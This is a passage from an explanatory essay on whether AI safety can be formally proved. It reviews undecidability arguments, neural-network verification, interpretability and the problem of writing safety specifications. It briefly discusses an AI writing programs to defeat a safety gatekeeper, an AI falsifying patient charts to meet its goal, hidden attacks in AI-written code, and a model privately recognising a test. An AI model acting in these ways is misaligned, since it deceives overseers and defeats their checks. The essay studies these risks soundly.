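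Ordinary programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of those he could classify broke the rule about the safe. A 128-step test caught every program that broke it. He concluded that the obstacle is rare among ordinary programs but certain among programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. An AI with bad goals might well write such programs, so the results for random programs offer little reassurance about testing. A gatekeeper that rejects every program without a valid certificate does not need to distinguish ordinary programs from those written to defeat it.

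Linux already uses a gatekeeper like this for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the operating system's kernel. It admits only extensions that it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle gives this and proof-carrying code as examples of what is still possible. A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program, as long as it accepts the ones people need and never accepts a forbidden one.

Rejecting some safe programs may do little harm. The program that searches for its own certificate never opens the safe, so deleting its instruction to open the safe would not change its behavior, and the gatekeeper could then easily approve it. The same edit works for the Goldbach program, because it changes nothing if the conjecture is true and prevents a violation if the conjecture is false.

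In general, if a program can break a rule only through a particular instruction, then for every program that obeys the rule there is another that behaves identically and can be proved safe. For the rule about answering requests, designers can add a deadline and a default reply, which changes only the runs that would have taken too long. This approach works less well for a rule against harming people, because no single instruction causes harm.

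### Building a program together with its proof

People who want a safe AI need only one program that is capable enough and has a proof, not a way to judge every possible program, and they can design that program so that the proof is possible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) made this reply in detail in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accepted that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intended. They proposed starting with a few components proved to be aligned and combining them only in ways proved to preserve alignment. This could produce infinitely many AI systems, all proved aligned.

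Their main worked example concerns whether a system always finishes. Each layer of a typical neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a network with a finite number of layers also finishes in a fixed number of steps.

Alignment is harder to preserve than this, because safe components can combine into an unsafe system. Suppose an engineer fits a second pump and a second copy of the controller to the water tank. Each controller is provably safe when it works alone. But if both read 95 litres and run their pumps, they add 10 litres and the level reaches 105. Melo and colleagues require a proof for every way of combining components, but don't supply one for alignment in general.

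Melo and colleagues also want every AI to be guaranteed to halt. If an AI always halts and takes inputs of a fixed length of L bits, people could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and have a "judge function" assess each output. For an input of 1,000 characters, the number of cases has more than 2,400 digits. They therefore suggest running the judge function while the AI is in use and replacing any output it rejects with one it is known to accept. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge function.

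A language model can lose the guarantee of halting when it becomes an agent, because each call to the model may finish while the program around it keeps calling the model indefinitely. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into one of a few final states, perhaps 32, which experts could examine individually. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the AI's reward that grows until it exceeds anything the AI could gain by continuing. The counter is the stronger guarantee because it stops the program regardless of the program's objective.

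Halting is useful but not essential for a safety proof. The tank's controller is meant to run as long as the tank is in use, and its proof requires only that each step finishes and preserves the invariant. Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make an AI aligned, and that checking alignment may still take too long.

### Gumbau Mezquita's answer

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argued that the problem remains even if the AI is required to be finite and to halt. He agreed that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But the search may be impractical, and an AI that modifies itself will become a different system. He therefore thought the guarantee had to cover all possible finite systems. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that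 no algorithm can list all the statements in a certain logical language that are true of every finite structure.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every statement, but people can still prove many individual statements about infinitely many systems. The tank proof works for any capacity C above 5 litres, with no need to check each size separately, if the pump runs only when the tank holds C − 5 litres or less. Similarly, a safety proof for a self-improving AI needs to cover only the forms that the AI's approval mechanism allows, not every form that a finite system could take.

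Gumbau Mezquita used chess to show that even a finite problem can be too large for exhaustive search. He put the number of positions at about 10⁴⁴. But a proof can cover all of them without examining each one. For example, a bishop moves only diagonally, so one that starts on a white square can never reach a black square.

Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem about self-modification concerns a rule that turns each program into a modified version. If the rule meets certain conditions, including that it makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. He concluded that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system has stopped changing what it computes.

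A small example shows that the theorem does not support this conclusion. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers every input with a number. The modification rule compares the program's answer to each input with its answer to input 0. If the two answers are equal, the modified program returns that number plus 1. If they differ, the modified program never answers that input.

- A program that returns its input is safe at first. After the modification, it answers input 0 but no others, so it is unsafe. The rule meets the conditions of the theorem.
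- A program that always returns 0 turns into one that always returns 1, then one that always returns 2, and so on. It never stops changing what it computes, but it always answers.

Induction proves that the second program will stay safe forever. Nobody has a method that gives the right answer for every starting program, but someone who chose this program would not need one. The soundness proof for Milawa likewise covers every new checker that its users might install.

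Gumbau Mezquita also argued that a verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only finitely many of a system's behaviours, so an AI could always misbehave in a case the verifier did not inspect. This argument holds for a verifier that only runs tests, but not for a proof checker.

His argument that requiring proofs limits an AI's capability is stronger. An AI that must prove each action safe will have to forgo some safe and useful actions because their proofs are too long. It may find an alternative that is easier to prove safe, as with the edited Goldbach program, but the theorems don't determine how often this will work or how much capability the AI will lose.

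### Possible in principle

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that people who call Friendly AI impossible are making a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy agrees that researchers should study the problem closely before giving up, but concludes from his own analysis that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe.

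Yampolskiy also pointed out that nobody has proved that the control problem can be solved. This is a fair challenge to the reply from design, because Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a capable AI with a safety proof, but it doesn't show that one exists either. The best evidence that people can build useful software together with its proof comes from programs such as seL4 and CompCert, neither of which learns.

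## What is proved if the code is simple but what it learns is not?

Modern AI systems, unlike seL4 and CompCert, get most of their behaviour from training. The program that trains a neural network can fit on a page. But GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion learned weights, which would take about 5,500 years to read at one per second. A proof about the training code may therefore establish almost nothing about what the trained network will do.

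### What a proof about training covers

A training loop repeatedly measures a network's error on some data and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and w = 3 fits the data best. The error is (w − 3)², and its slope is 2(w − 3). At each step the loop subtracts a tenth of the slope from w, which reduces the distance between w and 3 by 20%. If w starts at 0, it is within 0.0001 of 3 after 50 steps.

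It is easy to prove that this loop gets arbitrarily close to 3. A programmer could also prove that the loop calculates the slope correctly, stops on schedule and never opens a file it shouldn't. But the 3 came from the data, and with different data the same loop would settle just as reliably on −3.

A proof that holds for all possible data can establish only what all the networks trained on that data have in common. If some data would produce a harmful network, no such proof can rule out harm.

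Suppose an engineer trains a network to run the water tank's pump by copying a human operator. In every record, the level was below 90 litres and the pump was on. A network that always runs the pump matches the records perfectly, so the training loop may well produce one. The tank will then overflow, even though the loop behaved exactly as proved.

A proof could instead refer to the exact training data and starting weights, which together with the code determine the finished network. In practice, the only known way to find that network's weights is to run the training. People would then still have to prove something about the network.

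This objection applies only partly to Yudkowsky's plan, which allowed for unreadable beliefs as long as the goal and the choice of actions stayed outside the learned weights. A language model has no such separate part to verify.

Even a design that kept the goal separate would have to connect it to something the AI had learned. If the goal is a patient's recovery, some quantity in the learned world model has to represent recovery. If that quantity instead tracks whether the patient's chart is marked "recovered", the AI could falsify charts and still be provably faithful to its goal.

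### Verifying the finished network

Researchers can also prove properties of the trained weights without analyzing the training. Since 2020 they have compared their tools for doing this in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. A tool has a limited time to either prove that the requirement holds for every input in the range or find an input that breaks it.

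Many networks are built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, has two units, a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x), and outputs a − b. The requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

- A tool first tries rough limits. Since a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, the output is at most 2. This does not prove the requirement.
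- The tool then splits the problem. If x is negative, b is 0 and a is x + 1, so the output is less than 1.
- If x is 0 or more, both units are on, and the output is (x + 1) − x, which is exactly 1.

The output is therefore never more than 1. The best tools combine this splitting with better limits. Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, but good limits usually eliminate most of them early.

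The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from 275 learned weights to 138 million:

| What the network does | Learned weights | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a simulated drone | 275 | The drone is stable within a certain region |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | Every point near a known sentence gets the right label |
| Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten rules |
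| Recognises objects, using a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays right if each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Recognises objects in photographs | 138 million | The label stays right if certain pixels change slightly |

The main track had 3,373 problems and an extended track had another 245. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

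These proofs are about learned weights, so it is possible to verify some properties of a neural network. But most of the requirements are modest. For the largest network, the tools had to show that small changes to a photograph would not change the label the network gives it. Such a proof covers only that photograph and slight variations of it.

Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain that the researchers who supplied the competition's two transformers cut them down to two and three layers and replaced one of their standard components. These networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

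The closest problems to the overflow tank involve controllers for simple machines. The tools have to prove that a machine starting in a certain set of safe states will never leave that set, and the proof covers every state within fixed limits. The controllers are networks with between 1,000 and 4,000 weights. The drone problem is similar, but its designers used another small network, trained to imitate a drone, to describe how the drone moves, so a proof that is correct for that network might not hold for the drone itself.

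The proof for the sentence classifier leaves a lot out. One version of the classifier has to recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A large language model helps turn the sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers. The tools verify the small network for every point in a box that contains several known paraphrases. They do not verify the language model, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

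People also have to trust the tools. Ladner and colleagues counted one result from α,β-CROWN that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 94 from another leading tool, and 955 from an early prototype. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and its developers had Claude write it in two months. A tool's history would matter much less if the tool had to supply a proof that a small checker could examine, as in Lean. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually, but in 2026 a tool could report that a requirement held without supplying one.

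In 2025 the organisers also found that the same input could break a requirement on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the two computers rounded their calculations differently. As with binary search, a proof about ideal numbers may not apply to the numbers a computer uses.

### Why small networks can be hard to verify

Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of test problems that shows why no tool is likely to be fast on every network. Its designer started with 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether each letter can be set to true or false so that every condition holds.

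A ReLU network can represent such a puzzle. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the condition "A or B or not C" fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. The unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each condition, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. A few more units rule out inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false.

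Proving that the total can never be 0 is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 conditions needs only 700 units, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to set the variables. If a tool could settle every question about ReLU networks in time that grew only as a fixed power of their size, it could do the same for every 3-SAT puzzle. Nobody has found a method that does this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

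This limit applies to tools that must handle every network, so the reply to Rice's theorem also works here. Engineers can choose networks that are easy to verify, and several groups train networks for this purpose. Nobody has yet trained a leading language model that way.

### Guarantees for full-size language models

Researchers have proved narrower results about large language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to calculate how likely a model's response to a particular prompt is to pass a test.

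Suppose the test is that the response must not reveal a certain email address. The method keeps a tree of possible responses and always explores the most probable unfinished branch. At the start, the chance of passing could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If a refusal with a probability of 65% passes, the chance is at least 65%. If a response with a probability of 15% reveals the address, the chance is at most 85%. The remaining 20% belongs to responses that the method has not examined. The limits are valid whenever the search stops.

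Wadhwa and colleagues used this to test five models, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, for leaked private information, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, their method found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling. It is useful because a harmful response may be too rare to turn up in a few hundred samples.

However, each result covers a single prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token prompts has 470 digits. Wadhwa and colleagues can draw prompts at random and make a statistical claim about the rest, but that claim is not a proof about every prompt, and an attacker does not choose prompts at random. The guarantee also depends on the program that judges the responses. If that program can't detect a subtle security flaw, a response containing the flaw counts as safe.

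### Writing AI as readable code

If the weights are the obstacle, one solution is to have fewer of them. In the 2024 proposal *Constructability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon, of the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, suggested that language models should write AI systems as ordinary code. A language model would improve such a system through pull requests, which are proposed changes that people and other models review and can accept or reject. Automatic tests would check every part separately. If the system began to pursue the wrong aim, a reviewer could find the lines responsible and see who had added them and why.

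They did not ask for a proof, because they expected readable code to be far easier to produce than verified code and distrusted proofs that depend on a detailed model of the real world. But readable code with separate parts also made it possible to verify seL4 and CompCert, so their method could produce the kind of code a later proof would need.

Their best evidence was the chess program Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528, far above any human's, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. This shows that readable code can become much more capable without becoming much longer. But Stockfish's developers did eventually add the network, and chess has exact rules that fit in a short program.

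For less tidy subjects, Segerie and Gédéon roughly estimated that a person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, those concepts would take 100 million lines, which they said was about the size of macOS. Writing that much code seems more feasible now that an AI system has produced 17 million lines of Lean for a single proof, but it is less clear whether ten lines are enough for each concept.

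They tested this with a program that recognises a class of flowers, mostly daisies. Instead of training one network on whole images, they divided the task:

1. Claude helped to draw up lists of the parts that make up an object. For the flowers, they used a simple list with a head, a leaf and a stem, where the head consists of petals and a disk.
2. Another program cut the images into segments, and the researchers sorted these by hand because language models made too many mistakes.
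3. They trained a network with 960 weights to recognise each basic part. Each was about 90% accurate.
4. Tiny networks with 25 weights combined the results, first into a flower head and then into a whole flower.

The finished program was right 76% of the time on a set of images where guessing would have been right half the time. An ordinary network of similar size was right 92% of the time. The division into parts did work in one respect, since replacing the petal network with another one, trained separately, caused no noticeable loss of accuracy.

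The experiment was small and still relied on trained networks for the petals and leaves. The drop from 92% to 76% is large for a task as simple as recognising a daisy. Segerie and Gédéon described their argument as speculative, and thought the case for the method's feasibility was stronger than the case for its safety. They considered it an open question whether code of this kind could ever match AlphaZero, the neural network that mastered Go, or even GPT-2, an early language model.

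The method would also need a powerful language model to write the code, and nobody can verify that model. Segerie and Gédéon would keep the model confined to a laboratory and release only the code. But a programmer who wants to hide an attack can often make it look like an innocent mistake, and reviewers would have to find it among millions of lines. Segerie and Gédéon assumed for the time being that such deception would not be a problem. A proof would help more than a review, at least for requirements that people could state exactly.

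### Extracting programs and shortening proofs

Max Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, argues that people should have their most powerful neural networks discover new algorithms and then write out what they have learned as verified software, rather than put the networks in charge of anything. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket, Tegmark said, nobody would send Bengio up to steer it. They would ask him to write the program, and then they would verify it.

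His group at MIT had already tried a version of this in 2024, on very small networks. Their method, MIPS, starts with a network that reads its input one step at a time and carries a few numbers forward as its memory. It looks for a regular pattern in those numbers, replaces them with whole numbers, searches for short formulas that describe each step, and produces a Python program. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers has to remember only whether to carry a 1, so its memory can shrink to a single digit.

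MIPS recovered a working program for 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 by writing programs directly, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 could not. All of the tasks had short exact solutions, so the results don't show whether a network that recognises faces or writes essays contains a program that anyone could extract.

Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be exported as code. People, unlike cats, can write down some of what they know. This is somewhat encouraging, but people have never managed to write down how they recognise a friend's face, even though they have been recognising faces for much longer than they have been doing algebra.

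In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues kept the weights unchanged and looked for shorter proofs about them. They studied small transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest, and tried to prove that each one was right on at least a certain share of all inputs.

If the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, a proof can run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This requires no understanding of the network, but it becomes impractical for longer inputs. If someone discovers that the network works by giving the most weight to the largest number it has read, a proof could instead compare numbers two at a time, with only 4,096 pairs to check.

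Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, and more accurate understanding led to stronger guarantees. Researchers can therefore test an explanation of a network by using it in a proof, since a correct explanation should make the proof shorter without making the guarantee much weaker.

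Their main difficulty was the small errors in approximate explanations. Suppose a network has 100 parts, and the explanation of each is off by up to 0.01. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the errors all have the same sign and add up to 1. A large language model has far more than 100 parts, so an explanation that is good enough for most scientific purposes could still be useless for a proof.

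### Was unreadable AI inevitable?

Yudkowsky complains that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices", tables of learned weights that nobody understands. People who think this was avoidable often compare AI with secure software, which engineers design from the start so that a proof is possible. In the same way, researchers might have designed a learning algorithm that stored each concept in a known format, with beliefs in one place and goals in another. The AI would have learned that tyres are usually black without anyone typing it in, and people would have known where to look for that fact.

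The other side points to the history of AI. In the 1980s researchers built expert systems out of rules and definitions, and a project called Cyc collected hand-written common sense for decades. From the 1990s onwards, statistical methods overtook these hand-written systems in language and vision, probably because perception depends on many weak clues. A program that tells a blurred 1 from a blurred 7 has to weigh hundreds of pixels, and any accurate description of how it does so will contain a large table of numbers.

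Legg proved that powerful predictors must be complex. Some people also cite this theorem, but complex things can still be readable. An encyclopedia, for example, has enormous Kolmogorov complexity, and anyone can look up an entry in it.

The history is stronger evidence. It shows that researchers who accepted unreadable systems made faster progress, so insisting on readable ones would have slowed a team down. But it mostly concerns knowledge that people wrote by hand, and it doesn't rule out that a machine could learn knowledge in a readable form.

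Trained networks may also be easier to read than either side assumed. For years, researchers thought that a typical neuron (a single unit in a network) responded to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's 2026 paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this mixing came mostly from flaws in early networks and in the tools for studying them. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one famous image network made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the network's design, at least 99% did. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

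Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out individual neurons in publicly available models and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained for the job. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomed the Goodfire research but noted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

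Knowing what a neuron usually responds to does not prove that a model is safe. According to testingthewaters, Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its error by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that the model's performance depends mostly on a small share of its activations. But a safety proof would still have to cover the other 92%, because a rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on them.

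The largest laboratories have meanwhile become less ambitious. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, co-written by Smith, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems it could make progress on directly. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write.

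Translating a network's internal activity into ordinary language has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured something about the state. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention it.

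Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools like these, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools also can't replace a proof, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions. The translator is itself a large neural network, so proving its descriptions correct would require verifying another set of unreadable weights.

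## Can safety be written down precisely enough to prove?

Even if researchers could prove any true statement about a neural network, they would still have to choose which statement to prove. Many critics think this is the hardest part of the plan, because making the core smaller does not simplify the safety requirement. For example, proving that a program never harms anyone requires the same definition of harm whether the program has a thousand lines or a billion.

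### One rule and its three difficult words

Hardly anyone would object to a rule that an AI must refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to prevent such attacks. In the scenario they discuss, a terrorist group has an AI design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and releases the virus from drones.

A chatbot receives text and returns text. To prove that it obeys the rule, someone has to define the set of forbidden exchanges using only the characters in that text.

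"Virus" is hard to define precisely enough for a proof because the same viral genome can be written as a string of letters, a column of numbers or a series of laboratory steps that don't include its name. Whether the virus is harmful depends on what it would do inside a human body, which the text doesn't describe.

"Terrorist" is even harder to define, because it describes the user. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist can type the same question. A program that sees only the question has to treat them alike, because no definition based only on its input can tell them apart.

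An answer helps an attack if it makes the attack more likely to succeed. Whether it does depends on what the attackers already know and what else they could look up. They might also ask twenty questions from twenty accounts, each with an answer that is harmless on its own.

A program that never answers satisfies the rule under any definition, but it is hard to forbid the dangerous exchanges while still letting a doctor ask about influenza.

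Nobody can precisely define even "dog" for a program that classifies images. A 1,024 by 1,024 pixel colour image consists of about 3.1 million numbers, and the specification would have to be a formula that determines from those numbers whether the image shows a dog. The closest thing anyone has is another trained network. If that network serves as the specification, a proof can show only that the new network agrees with the old one, including where the old one is wrong.

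People can sometimes replace an undefinable word with one they can define. For example, a company could register biologists and answer certain questions only for users with valid credentials. That rule is exact, but it keeps out everyone without credentials, and a terrorist might steal some. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have been correct during those years, even though the code was easy to guess.

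They want people to write the specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing is missing. This works if people can read the result. If an AI turned "nobody can fly this plane into a building" into a million lines of mathematics, the proof might be perfect, but the specification, which would be part of the trusted base, would be as hard to understand as a network's weights.

### Why a list of values would be long

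Yudkowsky has long argued that no short rule captures what people value. In one example, a man asks a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. The machine satisfies his exact words by blowing up the building, which throws her body clear. The man could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive in a coma. If he adds that she must be unhurt, a firefighter might die saving her. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares all the person's values.

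In other words, he thinks human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. Leaving even one value out of a description of them can cause a large error. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of effort among health, wealth and friendship, but its goal mentions only health and wealth. Any effort spent on friendship would lower its score, so it spends none.

This argument is strong against giving a powerful AI a short list of goals and letting it reshape the world, but weaker against a safety rule that only limits what a particular machine may do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Nora Ammann, 2025) makes this distinction. A designer can specify which conditions a power grid must never enter without specifying everything people want from electricity. Such a rule can be short, but it protects people only from the failures it covers.

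### Pointing at values instead of listing them

A specification can be short if the information it depends on already exists somewhere. A telephone directory with a million entries has high Kolmogorov complexity, but "look up the number in the directory" is a short instruction. Human values already exist in people, so a short specification might tell an AI to find out what people value and act on that.

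In 2004, Yudkowsky made a proposal of this kind, called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

The instruction to do what people want is short in English, but a proof needs a definition of "want", and people's words, choices and later regrets often conflict. If the definition is based on what people approve of, the AI could satisfy it by changing people until they approve of something easy to achieve. Yudkowsky's version is meant to avoid this by using what people would want if they were better informed, but "better informed" then needs a definition that excludes manipulation.

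The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected that this worry assumes a very stupid AI. He argued that an AI that couldn't see the difference between making people happy and putting them all on a dopamine drip would misunderstand too much else to be dangerous. The usual reply is that an AI may understand perfectly what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. A superintelligence could explain how they should have written that goal, but they have to write it before the superintelligence exists.

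This reply is right that understanding a goal is different from having it. But the designers of a seed AI expected to start with a program that understood almost nothing, whereas today's language models can already discuss in great detail what people mean by happiness. Designers could therefore try to connect the goal to a concept that a model has already learned. They would then face the same problem as with the AI that falsifies patients' charts, because nobody has a formal statement of the right concept to compare the learned one with.

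### Proofs about the physical world

Even if people agreed on an exact definition of harm, they would also need a world model to prove that an AI's actions won't cause any. A world model is a mathematical description of the environment and how actions affect it. The faulty gauge in the water tank example showed that one false statement about the world can make a correct proof fail.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposed giving AI systems safety guarantees relative to a world model. Andrew Dickson responded the same year to that paper and to Tegmark and Omohundro's manifesto, arguing that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach in the near term.

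Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with the help of a computer system that engineers had formally verified. The verification covered the system's internal logic, but it didn't guarantee a successful landing or rule out a defective transistor. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

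Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson thought the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person was to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would take more than a million petabytes.

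Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, as it now has. But he doubted that it would solve the modelling problems before it became superintelligent, and he thought a solution after that would come too late.

#### Models that are loose but true

Ammann replied that a model can be useful without being precise. It can leave many details unspecified as long as its claims are true. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not its exact value. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation because it includes everything that can happen and some things that can't.

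Suppose a delivery drone must never touch a building. Its designers can't predict every gust of wind, but they may be able to show that no gust moves the drone more than 2 metres between corrections. If the drone's planned path always stays at least 5 metres from any building, the drone itself will stay at least 3 metres away as long as that limit holds.

A looser limit is more likely to hold but makes the drone less useful. If the designers allow for gusts that move it 50 metres, the proof will cover almost any storm, but the drone won't be able to fly down a street.

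Omohundro also pointed out that people can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. If someone pulls a weight on an ideal spring 10 centimetres to one side and lets go, conservation of energy implies that it will never swing farther than 10 centimetres. This is an invariant, like the ones in proofs about software. But nobody has found a similar law for what a person will do after reading a persuasive message.

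Ammann used the same idea for viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, a program could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires modelling a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres rather than a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

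That is a good answer to the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough. However, the test only shows that a virus can't enter human cells, and such a virus could still cause a famine by killing wheat. Ammann also accepts that a full defence built on this test is too hard for current technology.

Dickson and Ammann also disagree about how strong a guarantee has to be. Ammann says that the framework never promised complete safety, and that a proof might show, for example, that the chance of a failure is at most 1%. Dickson thinks a 1% bound would be of little use for a machine that makes DNA. If each order had an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen, someone who placed 100 orders would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. A bound of one in a trillion would be useful, but proving it would require a correspondingly accurate model.

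#### Unknown physics and hostile designers

Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a real AGI would stay close to its original goal. He thought such a proof might be possible only for an imaginary design that needed an infeasible amount of computing power.

Such proofs depend on current science, as Goertzel points out, but Omohundro considers known physics extremely accurate except in extreme conditions, such as near a black hole. A critic replied that nobody can calculate what the fundamental laws predict for most everyday events, such as turbulence in water. Both points are sound, and together they suggest that new physics is a smaller danger than the approximations engineers use because they can't calculate from the fundamental laws.

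Omohundro noted that engineers have built millions of bridges using models that work very well, and suggested writing the design rules in Lean so that a checker could confirm that each new bridge follows them. The critic answered that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still build in a fatal flaw. The rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants new rules that cover every action such an adversary could take, but nobody has written them, even for bridges.

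Tegmark and Omohundro give a more general argument for requiring proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. But the violation might happen only in a situation that the axioms allow but that can't occur in the real world, like the gust that moves a drone 50 metres. A missing proof may therefore mean that the system is dangerous, or only that the axioms are too weak to rule out impossible situations.

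Even an accurate model has to describe the machine actually in use. Dickson asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, with no hidden wires or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests cryptographic labels and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but people would have to trust the hardware, and Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and reliable sensors among the unsolved problems.

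#### What the defenders leave out

Ammann says this approach suits subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is much less suitable when the outcome depends on individual people's behavior. Ammann does not consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open as ordinary language. By this account, the rule about terrorists and viruses is outside the approach's scope when applied to a chatbot.

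Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, complained in a comment on Ammann's post that the proposal's advocates use closed, well-understood problems to argue that it is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He wanted to see a working demonstration and doubted that anyone could build a model that was both true and tight enough to be useful.

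He is right that success with a power grid would not make a chatbot safe. But some of the worst things an AI could do involve grids, laboratories and computer networks, and protecting those better would matter even if no one ever found a way to specify safe conversation.

### An email server that leaks secrets

Specifications also fail in ordinary software, where every word has an exact definition. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala gives the example of an employee who asks an email server for a list of messages. The specification requires the list to contain exactly the messages in the employee's inbox, in any order.

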